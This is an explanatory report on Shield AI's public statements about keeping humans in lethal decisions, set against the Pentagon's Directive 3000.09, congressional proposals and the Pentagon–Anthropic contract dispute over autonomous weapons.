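# Shield AI's public position on human judgment and lethal autonomous weapons

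## Shield AI and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Shield AI, a defence company based in San Diego, makes drones and the software that flies them without a human pilot. Its co-founder and president, Brandon Tseng, has said publicly that people should make the decision to use lethal force. The US Department of Defense's policy on this question, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", permits more than Tseng's statements suggest and more than many Pentagon officials have believed.

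Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded the company in 2015 with Andrew Reiter and his brother Ryan, who had sold a start-up to Qualcomm. Mathews (2025) reports in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* that the founders turned down an early $5 million because it required them to give up military work. Their first product was a small quadcopter that flew into buildings ahead of soldiers to look for ambushes. It ran on Hivemind, software Shield AI calls an "AI pilot". Hivemind uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to build a model of the surroundings, plan routes and avoid threats without anyone steering remotely. In 2021 the company acquired the V-BAT, a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off vertically from a ship's deck, flies for up to 13 hours and costs about $1 million.

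The US Coast Guard and Marine Corps use the V-BAT drone, which Shield AI operates itself under nearly all of its American military contracts. Ukraine, the Netherlands, Japan, Romania, Indonesia and Egypt have also bought V-BATs, while Singapore and South Korea license the company's Hivemind software. Revenue was about $300 million in 2025, and Gary Steele, chief executive since May of that year, suspected that more than half of the business was international. Shield AI also wants other manufacturers to build Hivemind into their aircraft. The company says its software helped Honeywell Aerospace reach autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). Shield AI is also moving from surveillance aircraft to combat aircraft. On 3 November 2026 it showed the first full-scale prototype of the X-BAT, a jet-powered combat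 drone that Trevithick (2026) calls "extremely ambitious" in *Prototype X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Unveiled*.

### Why jamming raises the question of who fires

Russian jammers in Ukraine cut the radio and GPS signals that most drones depend on. The first V-BATs that Shield AI sent there did not have Hivemind and could not cope with the jamming. Engineers spent about eight months adding it. Mathews reports that in the summer of 2024 the drone went through a two-day trial against seven jammers, then flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and spotted a Russian surface-to-air missile system. The Ukrainians hit the system with a rocket.

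On that mission the software found the target and people fired a separate weapon at it. This division is harder to keep when the aircraft that loses contact also carries the missile. A pilot who controls an armed drone by radio uses the same link to steer and to order it to fire, so jamming the link stops both. Software can take over the steering, but the designer has to decide in advance whether the aircraft must hold its fire, may go on to attack a target that a person chose earlier, or may choose a target itself.

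This problem is the main reason for military interest in the last option. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive during the Biden administration, argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

### Three categories of weapon

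The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026, but no replacement had become public by early December. The reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what the human operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon, usually called "human in the loop", is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a small drone made by the American firm AeroVironment that loiters until its operator picks a target and then dives into it. Earlier versions could continue the pursuit after losing the data link, but a person had already chosen the target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to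 a target only after launch, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected targets in front of it.

An *autonomous* weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that arguably fit this definition have existed since at least the early 1990s, such as the Israeli Harpy, which detects and attacks enemy radar emitters.

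*Operator-supervised* weapons, or "human on the loop" weapons, also choose and engage targets without an operator's consent, but an operator can step in and halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes them, although "human on the loop" suggests a midpoint between human and machine control. The US Navy has used one, Phalanx, since 1980. It is a large Gatling gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly and switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track.

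Tseng and much of the press use "fully autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon in which AI makes the final decision to kill, but the directive has no category by that name.

People who work with these definitions disagree about what they cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, identifies the "specific target group" as a weak point. The Pentagon gives examples (a particular formation of enemy tanks, a particular flight of aircraft) and rules out general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. A brigade might send a swarm of drones against a formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes ago, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a weapon that still counts as semi-autonomous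 does a good deal of searching and choosing itself.

A second difficulty is that the same hardware can belong in different categories depending on how an army uses it. Anduril, a competitor of Shield AI, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act. The Pentagon's rule partly addresses this by considering a weapon's intended modes of operation. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode must go through the procedure for autonomous weapons, and field commanders may not modify a weapon or use it outside the exempt categories without specific approval. On a plain reading, then, a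 promise to leave the autonomous mode switched off would not exempt the weapon from review.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The rule's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its glossary does not define the phrase.

The US government explained its thinking in an August 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It wrote that "appropriate" "is a flexible term", and that no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. The priority, on this view, is that machines carry out the intentions of the people who use them.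 A later submission, *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), includes among the uses of autonomy engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concludes in its *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The primer also states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

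Horowitz agrees on both points and gives an example. A commander authorises the use of force, and a pilot launches a missile into an area without communications. The missile then turns on its seeker, identifies an aircraft with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts two acts of human judgment, the authorisation and the launch, and compares the case with existing radar-guided missiles, which have less sophisticated seekers. The comparison is fair on accountability, since in both cases a named person decided to shoot. It is weaker on target selection, because that depends entirely on how narrowly the launch limited what the seeker could find.

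Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against such weapons. Its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the new policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### Testing, and limits of time and area

The main standard is flexible, but the rule also sets several more specific requirements. Each weapon must pass rigorous hardware and software checks, and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The trials must also look for unexpected behaviour. If later changes create new operating states, the Pentagon's testing director can order more tests. Operators need training, and controls that clearly show what the person must do and what the system will do.

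The Pentagon's rule allows for some risk. The Pentagon explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and degraded communications, and Shield AI built its business on systems that can withstand these conditions.

The weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. The directive sets no numerical limits for either. A weapon that cannot stay within the intended limits must break off the engagement or obtain further input from its operator. An aircraft that has lost its link cannot obtain that input until contact returns, so it would have to break off.

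### The two senior reviews

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, in addition to the ordinary procedures for buying weapons, unless it falls under a short list of exemptions. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of officials, lawyers and military staff supports them.

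In the first review, officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, respects the limits of time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look for a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the military must have demonstrated much of what it planned. Training and doctrine must be ready, a monitoring regime must be in place, tests must show that engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour, and the lawyers must have finished their work. Approval does not cover every later update, which could matter a great deal for a product whose main selling point is software. If new algorithms, missions or target sets take the weapon substantially beyond what the officials approved, it goes back through both stages.

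Horowitz points out that research, prototypes and early experiments come before the first review. A company can therefore fly an experimental combat drone long before anyone has to rule on how it will choose targets.

It is difficult for outsiders to tell how often the Pentagon has used the procedure. Before the 2023 update, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. But a 2024 law now requires the defence secretary to report to Congress every year on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

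Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel;
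- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer might.

Phalanx falls under the second of these. The exemptions remove only the senior reviews, so the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply. No exemption covers a lethal autonomous weapon that goes out to attack or selects people as targets. An armed drone that found and struck its own targets beyond the reach of its operators would need both approvals.

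In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews, so a weapon could still be fielded without them. The standard of human judgment and the testing rules would still apply, but the officials who would have verified compliance would no longer do so. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

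### Whom the directive binds

The directive applies to the office of the secretary of defense, the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the Defense Department's agencies, but not directly to Shield AI. The rules affect the company as conditions set by a customer, because the service that wants an autonomous weapon has to submit it for review and may support only systems that comply.

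Much of what Shield AI sells today falls outside the directive, which does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous. A V-BAT that carries only sensors is exempt even when its images lead directly to a rocket strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes changing this by treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. An armed X-BAT in American service would come under the current directive.

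The Pentagon approves foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through its existing checks on technology transfer and disclosure, but the directive does not require a foreign army to apply the American standard of human judgment once it owns the system. Perhaps half of Shield AI's business is abroad, so for many of its customers the limits on lethal autonomy come from their own governments, the terms of sale, or what the company is willing to build.

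## What Shield AI's leaders say, and their reasons

Brandon Tseng made his best-known statement on lethal force in a September 2024 interview at Shield AI's office in Arlington, Virginia. MacColl (2024) reported the interview for TechCrunch that October, in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*. They discussed completely autonomous weapons, which MacColl describes as those where "the AI itself decides when to kill". Tseng said that he had faced the moral decision about lethal force on the battlefield. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he said, calling this the position of both Shield AI and the US military. MacColl asked what would happen if the United States changed its position. "I think it's a crazy hypothetical," Tseng answered. "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that."

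Tseng was just as firm in 2026 on the podcast Rapid Response. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, he tells the host, Bob Safian, that the decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision". He attributes this policy to Shield AI, NATO and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He adds that even America's adversaries have claimed to want the same.

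Shield AI does not appear to have published a written policy on lethal decisions. Its values book (Shield AI, 2024), issued to staff in the same month as the TechCrunch interview, does not discuss who may order a machine to kill. In the book, the company promises to do the right thing "even at great personal cost or cost to our business". Tseng wrote the chapter on the motto "Do what honor dictates", a phrase he learned from an instructor in SEAL training.

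### The statements of 2023

A year before the TechCrunch interview, the company's leaders used language much closer to the Pentagon's. Jim Carlson, Shield AI's general counsel, is a former Marine attack helicopter pilot with more than 100 combat flights. In *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War*, a July 2023 essay on the company's website, Carlson (2023) calls the weaponisation of autonomous systems "inevitable" and says it has already happened. His example is the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s, which could search for Soviet vessels and attack them. He considers it "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon".

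Carlson says an ethical framework is therefore essential and finds one in Directive 3000.09. He summarises its requirements as rigorous testing, technology its operators can understand, and humans who "exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force", with options to limit an engagement by time, area and other parameters. The directive's requirement on human judgment is slightly weaker, since designs must only *allow* people to exercise it. He also leaves out the two senior reviews.

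Tseng took the same position in December 2023, in a written statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security. *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (Tseng, 2023) quotes the directive's standard and notes that it applies to "all systems, including lethal autonomous weapon systems". Tseng wrote that Shield AI saw no option but to comply and built its products accordingly. He repeated Carlson's sentences about inevitability and the Tomahawk word for word. He added that people had once doubted the missile would find its target, but that it was now "a generally trusted technology", and he expected autonomous software to earn trust in the same way.

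Nine months later he told MacColl that no one wanted fully autonomous weapons. The US Navy had wanted the Tomahawk enough to field it, so both statements can be true only if he meant something different by "fully autonomous" each time.

Other interviews do little to clarify this. In *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng* (2024), The War Zone asked Tseng whether humans are in the loop when weapons are involved. "Absolutely, 100% we have a ground control station," he replied, then described an engineer who briefed about 20 government customers while the team of V-BATs nominally under his control flew itself. The story is about supervising unarmed aircraft, so it leaves open who would approve a shot.

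Tseng's brother Ryan spoke for most of an hour at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in June 2025 without discussing lethal decisions. According to the transcript, *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), his goal is "mass deployment of hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal".

### The moral and legal case

Tseng's moral argument draws on his experience of having to decide whether to use lethal force. He believes a person should make that decision. He does not explain why, but his account of American practice suggests a reason. He told the Masters of Scale podcast that for every Hellfire missile fired from a Predator drone, his side called off 25 other missions because civilians might die or because nobody knew who was inside a building. Analysts studied each case for the risk to bystanders and the likelihood that the target was the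 enemy.

If Tseng's recollection is roughly right, much of the value of human judgment comes from people refusing to make some strikes. He offered the figure to explain why he trusts the US military with powerful technology. It also supports keeping people closely involved in each strike, since none of those analysts could stop a weapon that had flown beyond radio contact.

Carlson sees the law of war as the main safeguard. Every attack must distinguish combatants from civilians, and the risk to civilians must be proportionate to the military necessity. These duties fall on the people who use a weapon, whatever its technology. Carlson believes users can meet them as long as they understand what the weapon can do, how to limit where it operates, and how it might fail.

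He compares autonomous weapons with the Hellfire missiles he launched himself. A few went astray, but in a pattern that earlier testing had revealed. He chose his launch trajectory so that a stray missile would probably land where it endangered few people. He expects autonomous weapons to fail "occasionally and probabilistically" as well.

Shield AI's record gives some reason to doubt that software failures will be so regular. Ryan Tseng told CSIS about an early V-BAT flight in Ukraine in 2024. Engineers had designed the drone to use GPS up to 200 feet, where they expected jamming to begin, and then switch to another method of navigation. It lost GPS at about two feet and flew some 60 kilometres in the wrong direction. The drone carried no weapon, the team corrected the software within 24 hours, and the next mission succeeded. But the error came from a mistaken assumption about where jamming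 would begin, and engineers would not have predicted it by measuring how far missiles scatter around an aim point.

### Jamming, precision and deterrence

In 2023 Carlson wrote that Shield AI's focus was "not on automating lethality" but on resisting jamming, primarily so that drones could do reconnaissance without constant human contact. The argument has since widened to include weapons. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, an interview published in August, Tseng (2026) warns that much of the equipment Taiwan is buying will become "expensive, useless hardware" once China cuts off GPS and communications. He includes GPS-guided weapons and any system whose operator must maintain a live video or control link. By his brother's count, V-BATs had flown more than 170 missions in Ukraine by June 2025 without GPS at any point. That is good evidence that the company's navigation works, but not that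 its software can tell a legitimate target from a civilian one.

Both men also argue that autonomy will make war more precise. Carlson points out that bombs in the Second World War rarely landed within 1,000 feet of their targets, and he sees AI as the next step after guided munitions. He writes that giving up such software to increase human control would be like taking the laser guidance off a Hellfire missile and making the pilot do all the aiming, and that it would probably harm more civilians. Tseng said on the podcast that AI would make the battlefield "more precise and less destructive". In his August interview, he described a different benefit, that accurate targeting raises the probability of a kill and leaves more weapons for other targets. If an army uses those weapons for further strikes, it may cause just as much destruction despite being more precise.

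Tseng's most ambitious argument is that drones flown by AI could deter war. Aircraft carriers have long deterred adversaries from invading their neighbours, he argues, but those adversaries now have anti-ship missiles with enough range to keep the carriers away. He says millions of drones could take over that role, but software would have to fly them because no country can train enough pilots. He told the Senate forum that AI pilots, safeguarded by the Pentagon's ethical framework, could deter war on a scale not seen since the arrival of nuclear weapons. On the podcast he promised that Vladimir Putin would not have invaded Ukraine if the country had put even hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week earlier.

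Nobody can test that claim about Putin. Tseng also predicts that every modern military will announce a million-drone force within five years, and if so, the other side would have an equivalent deterrent. The argument mostly supports software that flies drones. It supports software that chooses targets only if the drones must also attack while jammed, which neither Tseng nor Carlson says outright.

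### Three meanings of "a human decides"

The phrase can describe quite different arrangements. A person may look at each target, such as a particular vehicle or fighter, and order the attack. A person may instead specify an area, a period and a kind of target in advance, and leave the weapon to find whatever matches. In the loosest arrangement, a person authorises the weapon's deployment and relies on its software for everything afterwards.

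In his remarks of 2024 and 2026, Tseng was comparing the decision to the one he had faced as a SEAL, so the most natural reading is that a person approves each target. On that reading, Shield AI's limit is stricter than the directive's, and Tseng is wrong to describe it as Pentagon policy. The limit would also exclude a missile that searches for ships by itself, as the Tomahawk could.

If he meant only that a human authorises deployment, the statement would be true of American policy but would rule out almost no weapons. A person makes that decision for every weapon, including the kind MacColl was asking about.

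Most of what the company has said is consistent if humans can exercise judgment by setting conditions in advance. This reading fits the directive's flexible standard and the Tomahawk example, in which the crew would have decided to fire the missile into waters where they expected Soviet ships. Tseng's explanation on the podcast also suggests it. He said that once the human has decided, the system helps to carry out "the commander's intent". He added that such systems will not take these decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so", which implies that humans could allow them. He compared the restriction to an on-off switch and said his self-driving Tesla will never decide to fly, because nobody engineered it to. But an engineer could build an armed drone to choose targets, so the restriction depends on how people design the drone and what orders they give.

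The jamming argument leads to the same conclusion. If a person approves a bridge or a fuel depot before launch, the weapon can strike it without a link. But in his August interview, Tseng dwells on mobile missile launchers, which American forces have struggled to find since the Gulf War. If a launcher moves after the link goes down, either someone else has to find it and pass on its position, which is a job Shield AI sells V-BAT for, or the weapon has to search for something that matches its instructions. A combat drone that did its own searching could still be carrying out a human decision, but only in the sense of applying conditions that a person had set.

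This reading makes "No one wants that" much harder to defend. Many people would call a missile fully autonomous if it searches an area and attacks what it finds there, as Tseng did in 2023.

### A strike that depends on a vehicle

Carlson's best example falls between approving a target and setting conditions. He writes that current guided munitions can home in on little besides a laser reflection or a GPS coordinate. An operator could instruct a more intelligent weapon to hit a specific location only if it confirms that an enemy military vehicle is there, and to abort otherwise.

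In this example, a human chooses the place, the launch time and the condition. The software checks whether the condition is met, and it can cancel the attack but cannot move it elsewhere. If it mistakes a farm lorry for an army one, the people in the lorry die because the software made an error and because a person chose to rely on it. Carlson would hold that person legally and morally responsible for the choice, which seems right provided the person knew how often such errors occur.

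Which of the directive's categories applies to the example depends on what the operator selected. Suppose a scout has seen a particular missile launcher parked in a clearing, and the weapon checks that it is still there. A human has selected the target, so the weapon looks semi-autonomous. The same is true if the target is a building and the vehicle outside only indicates that the enemy is using it. But suppose the operator knows only that enemy vehicles often stop at a certain crossroads, and would accept any of them as a target. The weapon then engages a vehicle that nobody had selected, either individually or as part of a "specific target group". In that case it is probably an autonomous weapon and would need both senior reviews.

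Carlson has good reason to say that the extra check can protect civilians. If a crew launches only at places it would have bombed anyway, software that can only cancel strikes cannot add to the harm. But a crew with such a check may well launch more often.

In a hypothetical example, a crew with ordinary bombs attacks 20 sites, two of which turn out to hold only civilians. Software that wrongly confirms an enemy vehicle at one in ten civilian-only sites would cut the expected number of mistaken strikes from two to 0.2. But if the crew trusts the software and launches at 200 less certain sites, half of which hold only civilians, the expected number rises to ten. Carlson's argument therefore holds only if commanders choose where to send the weapon as carefully as they chose where to attack before they had it.

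### The human "on the loop"

Armor Harris, who runs Shield AI's aircraft division, departed most clearly from Tseng's wording when the company unveiled the design of its X-BAT combat drone in October 2025. In TWZ's interview with him, *The Rise Of X-BAT*, the interviewer asks whether Shield AI is preparing for a time when the military no longer requires a human "in the loop" for attacks. Harris replies that the company believes a human should be "on-the-loop for an offensive kill decision", but that there are many scenarios.

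Harris outlines three scenarios for X-BAT. In one, it carries out electronic warfare or acts as a sensor while others do the shooting. In another, it patrols a defined block of airspace near an aircraft carrier and shoots at whatever enters, after checking electronically whether it is friend or foe. Harris likens this to the Phalanx gun and considers it "pretty uncontroversial". The comparison holds only while someone can supervise the jet. If the jet were out of contact, it would lose Phalanx's exemption from the senior reviews.

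In the offensive scenario, X-BAT receives orders to look for a particular target in a particular area. It is already authorised to attack if it can positively identify the target with two different kinds of sensing, its own or another aircraft's. A human has set the conditions, and the aircraft decides whether something meets them. An operator "on the loop" could call off the attack, but the directive would still class the weapon as autonomous.

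Harris also says that X-BAT can "hunt on its own" when no network is available. He was talking about its sensors, and he did not say whether it would be allowed to fire without a network link, when nobody can be on the loop.

In *Compliance by Design I* (2026), an outside legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, the researcher Gerald Mako writes that Hivemind keeps a human on the loop who can intervene in real time. According to Mako, the software proposes courses of action but does not independently authorise lethal force, and separate safety monitors keep its behaviour within set bounds. If so, a person would have to approve an attack before it happened, which is stricter than Harris's offensive scenario. Mako does not explain what Hivemind would do if the link failed between the proposal and the approval.

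### If American policy changed

Tseng never answered MacColl's question about a change in American policy, saying only that he could not imagine one. He has not said whether Shield AI would build everything that a permissive rule allowed. His Senate statement presents compliance with the directive as the standard Shield AI builds to, which might imply that the company would follow the Pentagon, but a company can comply with a permissive rule without building everything it allows. His August 2026 interview does not mention the pending rewrite of the directive.

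Tseng has said a little more about foreign customers, who by his estimate provided about two-thirds of revenue in the year before the podcast. They can choose not to tell Shield AI what happens on their missions, so the company may never learn how a customer decided to fire. Tseng leaves the choice of partners largely to the State Department, which governs defence exports, and told Masters of Scale that he had never completely disagreed with it. He said that if the department's approach ever differed greatly from the company's view of the world, "it's something we could take a look at", but he did not expect that to happen.

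## Whether it is true that no one wants such weapons

When Tseng said "No one wants that," he was referring to weapons whose AI decides when to kill, and whether he is right depends on which weapons fit that description. Many governments want uncrewed weapons, but these may still fire only when a remote operator tells them to. Fewer openly ask for autonomous weapons in the directive's sense, which choose and engage targets after a person has activated them, though American policy allows them. Hardly anyone argues in public for a weapon that kills without human judgment at any stage, including the decision to launch it.

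A military can want uncrewed weapons without wanting autonomous ones. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build up cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange", roughly by destroying things that cost more than the drones do. It could do much of this with drones that people fly by remote control, so despite its name, the command is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to choose targets.

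### What Congress has asked for

Congress has not banned lethal autonomous weapons, but it has asked for information about them in three successive defence acts. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The 2025 act added a yearly report on approvals and deployments, and the 2026 act added notices of waivers. Legislators would have had little reason to ask for a yearly account of deployments if they considered these weapons unthinkable.

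The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an engagement. They would also need fail-safes that restore manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

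Yet the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and Liang reads it as largely endorsing the department's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the language came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Other parts came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. The bill was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

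The Senate draft's effect on a jammed weapon depends on how strictly the Pentagon reads it. If an operator must be able to supervise and stop the weapon throughout its mission, the draft would rule out the missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can call back after launch. The missile might be allowed if the controls only have to work while the link lasts. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. Most of the new requirements concern the machine's controls and records, and they do not specify what a person must know about a target before sending a weapon after it.

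The draft is also weak on enforcement. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but gives fewer specifics. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill. Democrats in both chambers were objecting to the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of their views on autonomous weapons.

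The 2027 act was still not law on 3 December, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let Congress pass it together with a stopgap spending bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune said the defence bill had "come together" and that the text of a deal might appear that weekend. Until negotiators publish that text, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the Senate's rules on human judgment.

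In July, House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a human being. The bill's wording, as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, is looser. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, so a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches could comply.

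Another clause may be stricter in practice. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence. If this covers targets that a weapon finds in flight, commanders could hardly comply when a drone is out of radio contact, because they would not know what it had found.

It is unclear whether the House bill has advanced since July. Axios expected Congress to put any limits on military AI in the annual defence act. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

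Tseng is therefore right that Congress does not want machines to kill without human judgment, and members of both parties have tried to put that into law. But most of their proposals would regulate weapons that select their own targets, and the Senate committee wants the military to use more autonomy. If Tseng's "that" meant every weapon the directive defines as autonomous, he was wrong about Congress.

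### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Pentagon officials often describe American policy the way Tseng does. In 2026 one told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is incorrect if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, since the directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. The same official said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, which is closer to the rule.

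On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military use their AI models for "any lawful use". The main American restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons come from a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, so a supplier that agreed to those terms would be relying on the Pentagon to keep the restrictions in place.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract that barred the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company rejected changes that would have removed those limits. Tensions had already risen over the military's use of AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

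Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not call them wrong in principle. He objected that current AI models are too unreliable to power them, which would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment that trained soldiers do. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but according to Amodei the department had not accepted.

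Earlier the same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on X that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. He gave Anthropic until the next day to decide. He argued that a private company should not decide how the military conducts its operations, and that a supplier's restrictions could endanger a mission and the people on it. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label designed mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented".

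The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected governments, not software companies, should decide which weapons a country uses. But if it had no interest in lethal autonomous weapons, Anthropic's limit would have made little practical difference to it. It fought hard to remove the limit, which suggests that it wanted at least to keep the option, or that it did not trust a supplier to say which weapons count as "fully autonomous". Anthropic's position does not support Tseng either, since a limit justified by the technology's unreliability no longer holds once the technology is good enough.

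### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

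A Small Wars Journal summary (2026) describes the yearly review as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This is a weaker condition than human judgment over the use of force, because a weapon could meet it if an authorised commander had sent it out, no matter how many decisions were then left to the weapon. The new directive could still require both.

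The memorandum also affects companies that set their own limits. Agencies must use their contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy, although officials can grant waivers of up to a year. It is unclear from the summary how agencies should treat a company that refuses from the outset to build a function, which is different from switching it off later.

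Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, worried that a rushed rewrite would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead allies to withdraw American access to bases and airspace, and that an adversary might try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked what would prevent this, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS published its report.

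Horowitz, who oversaw the previous rewrite, was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, since commanders have their own reasons to avoid ones that misfire. He still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. A statute would be harder to undo because the Pentagon could not change it at the next yearly review.

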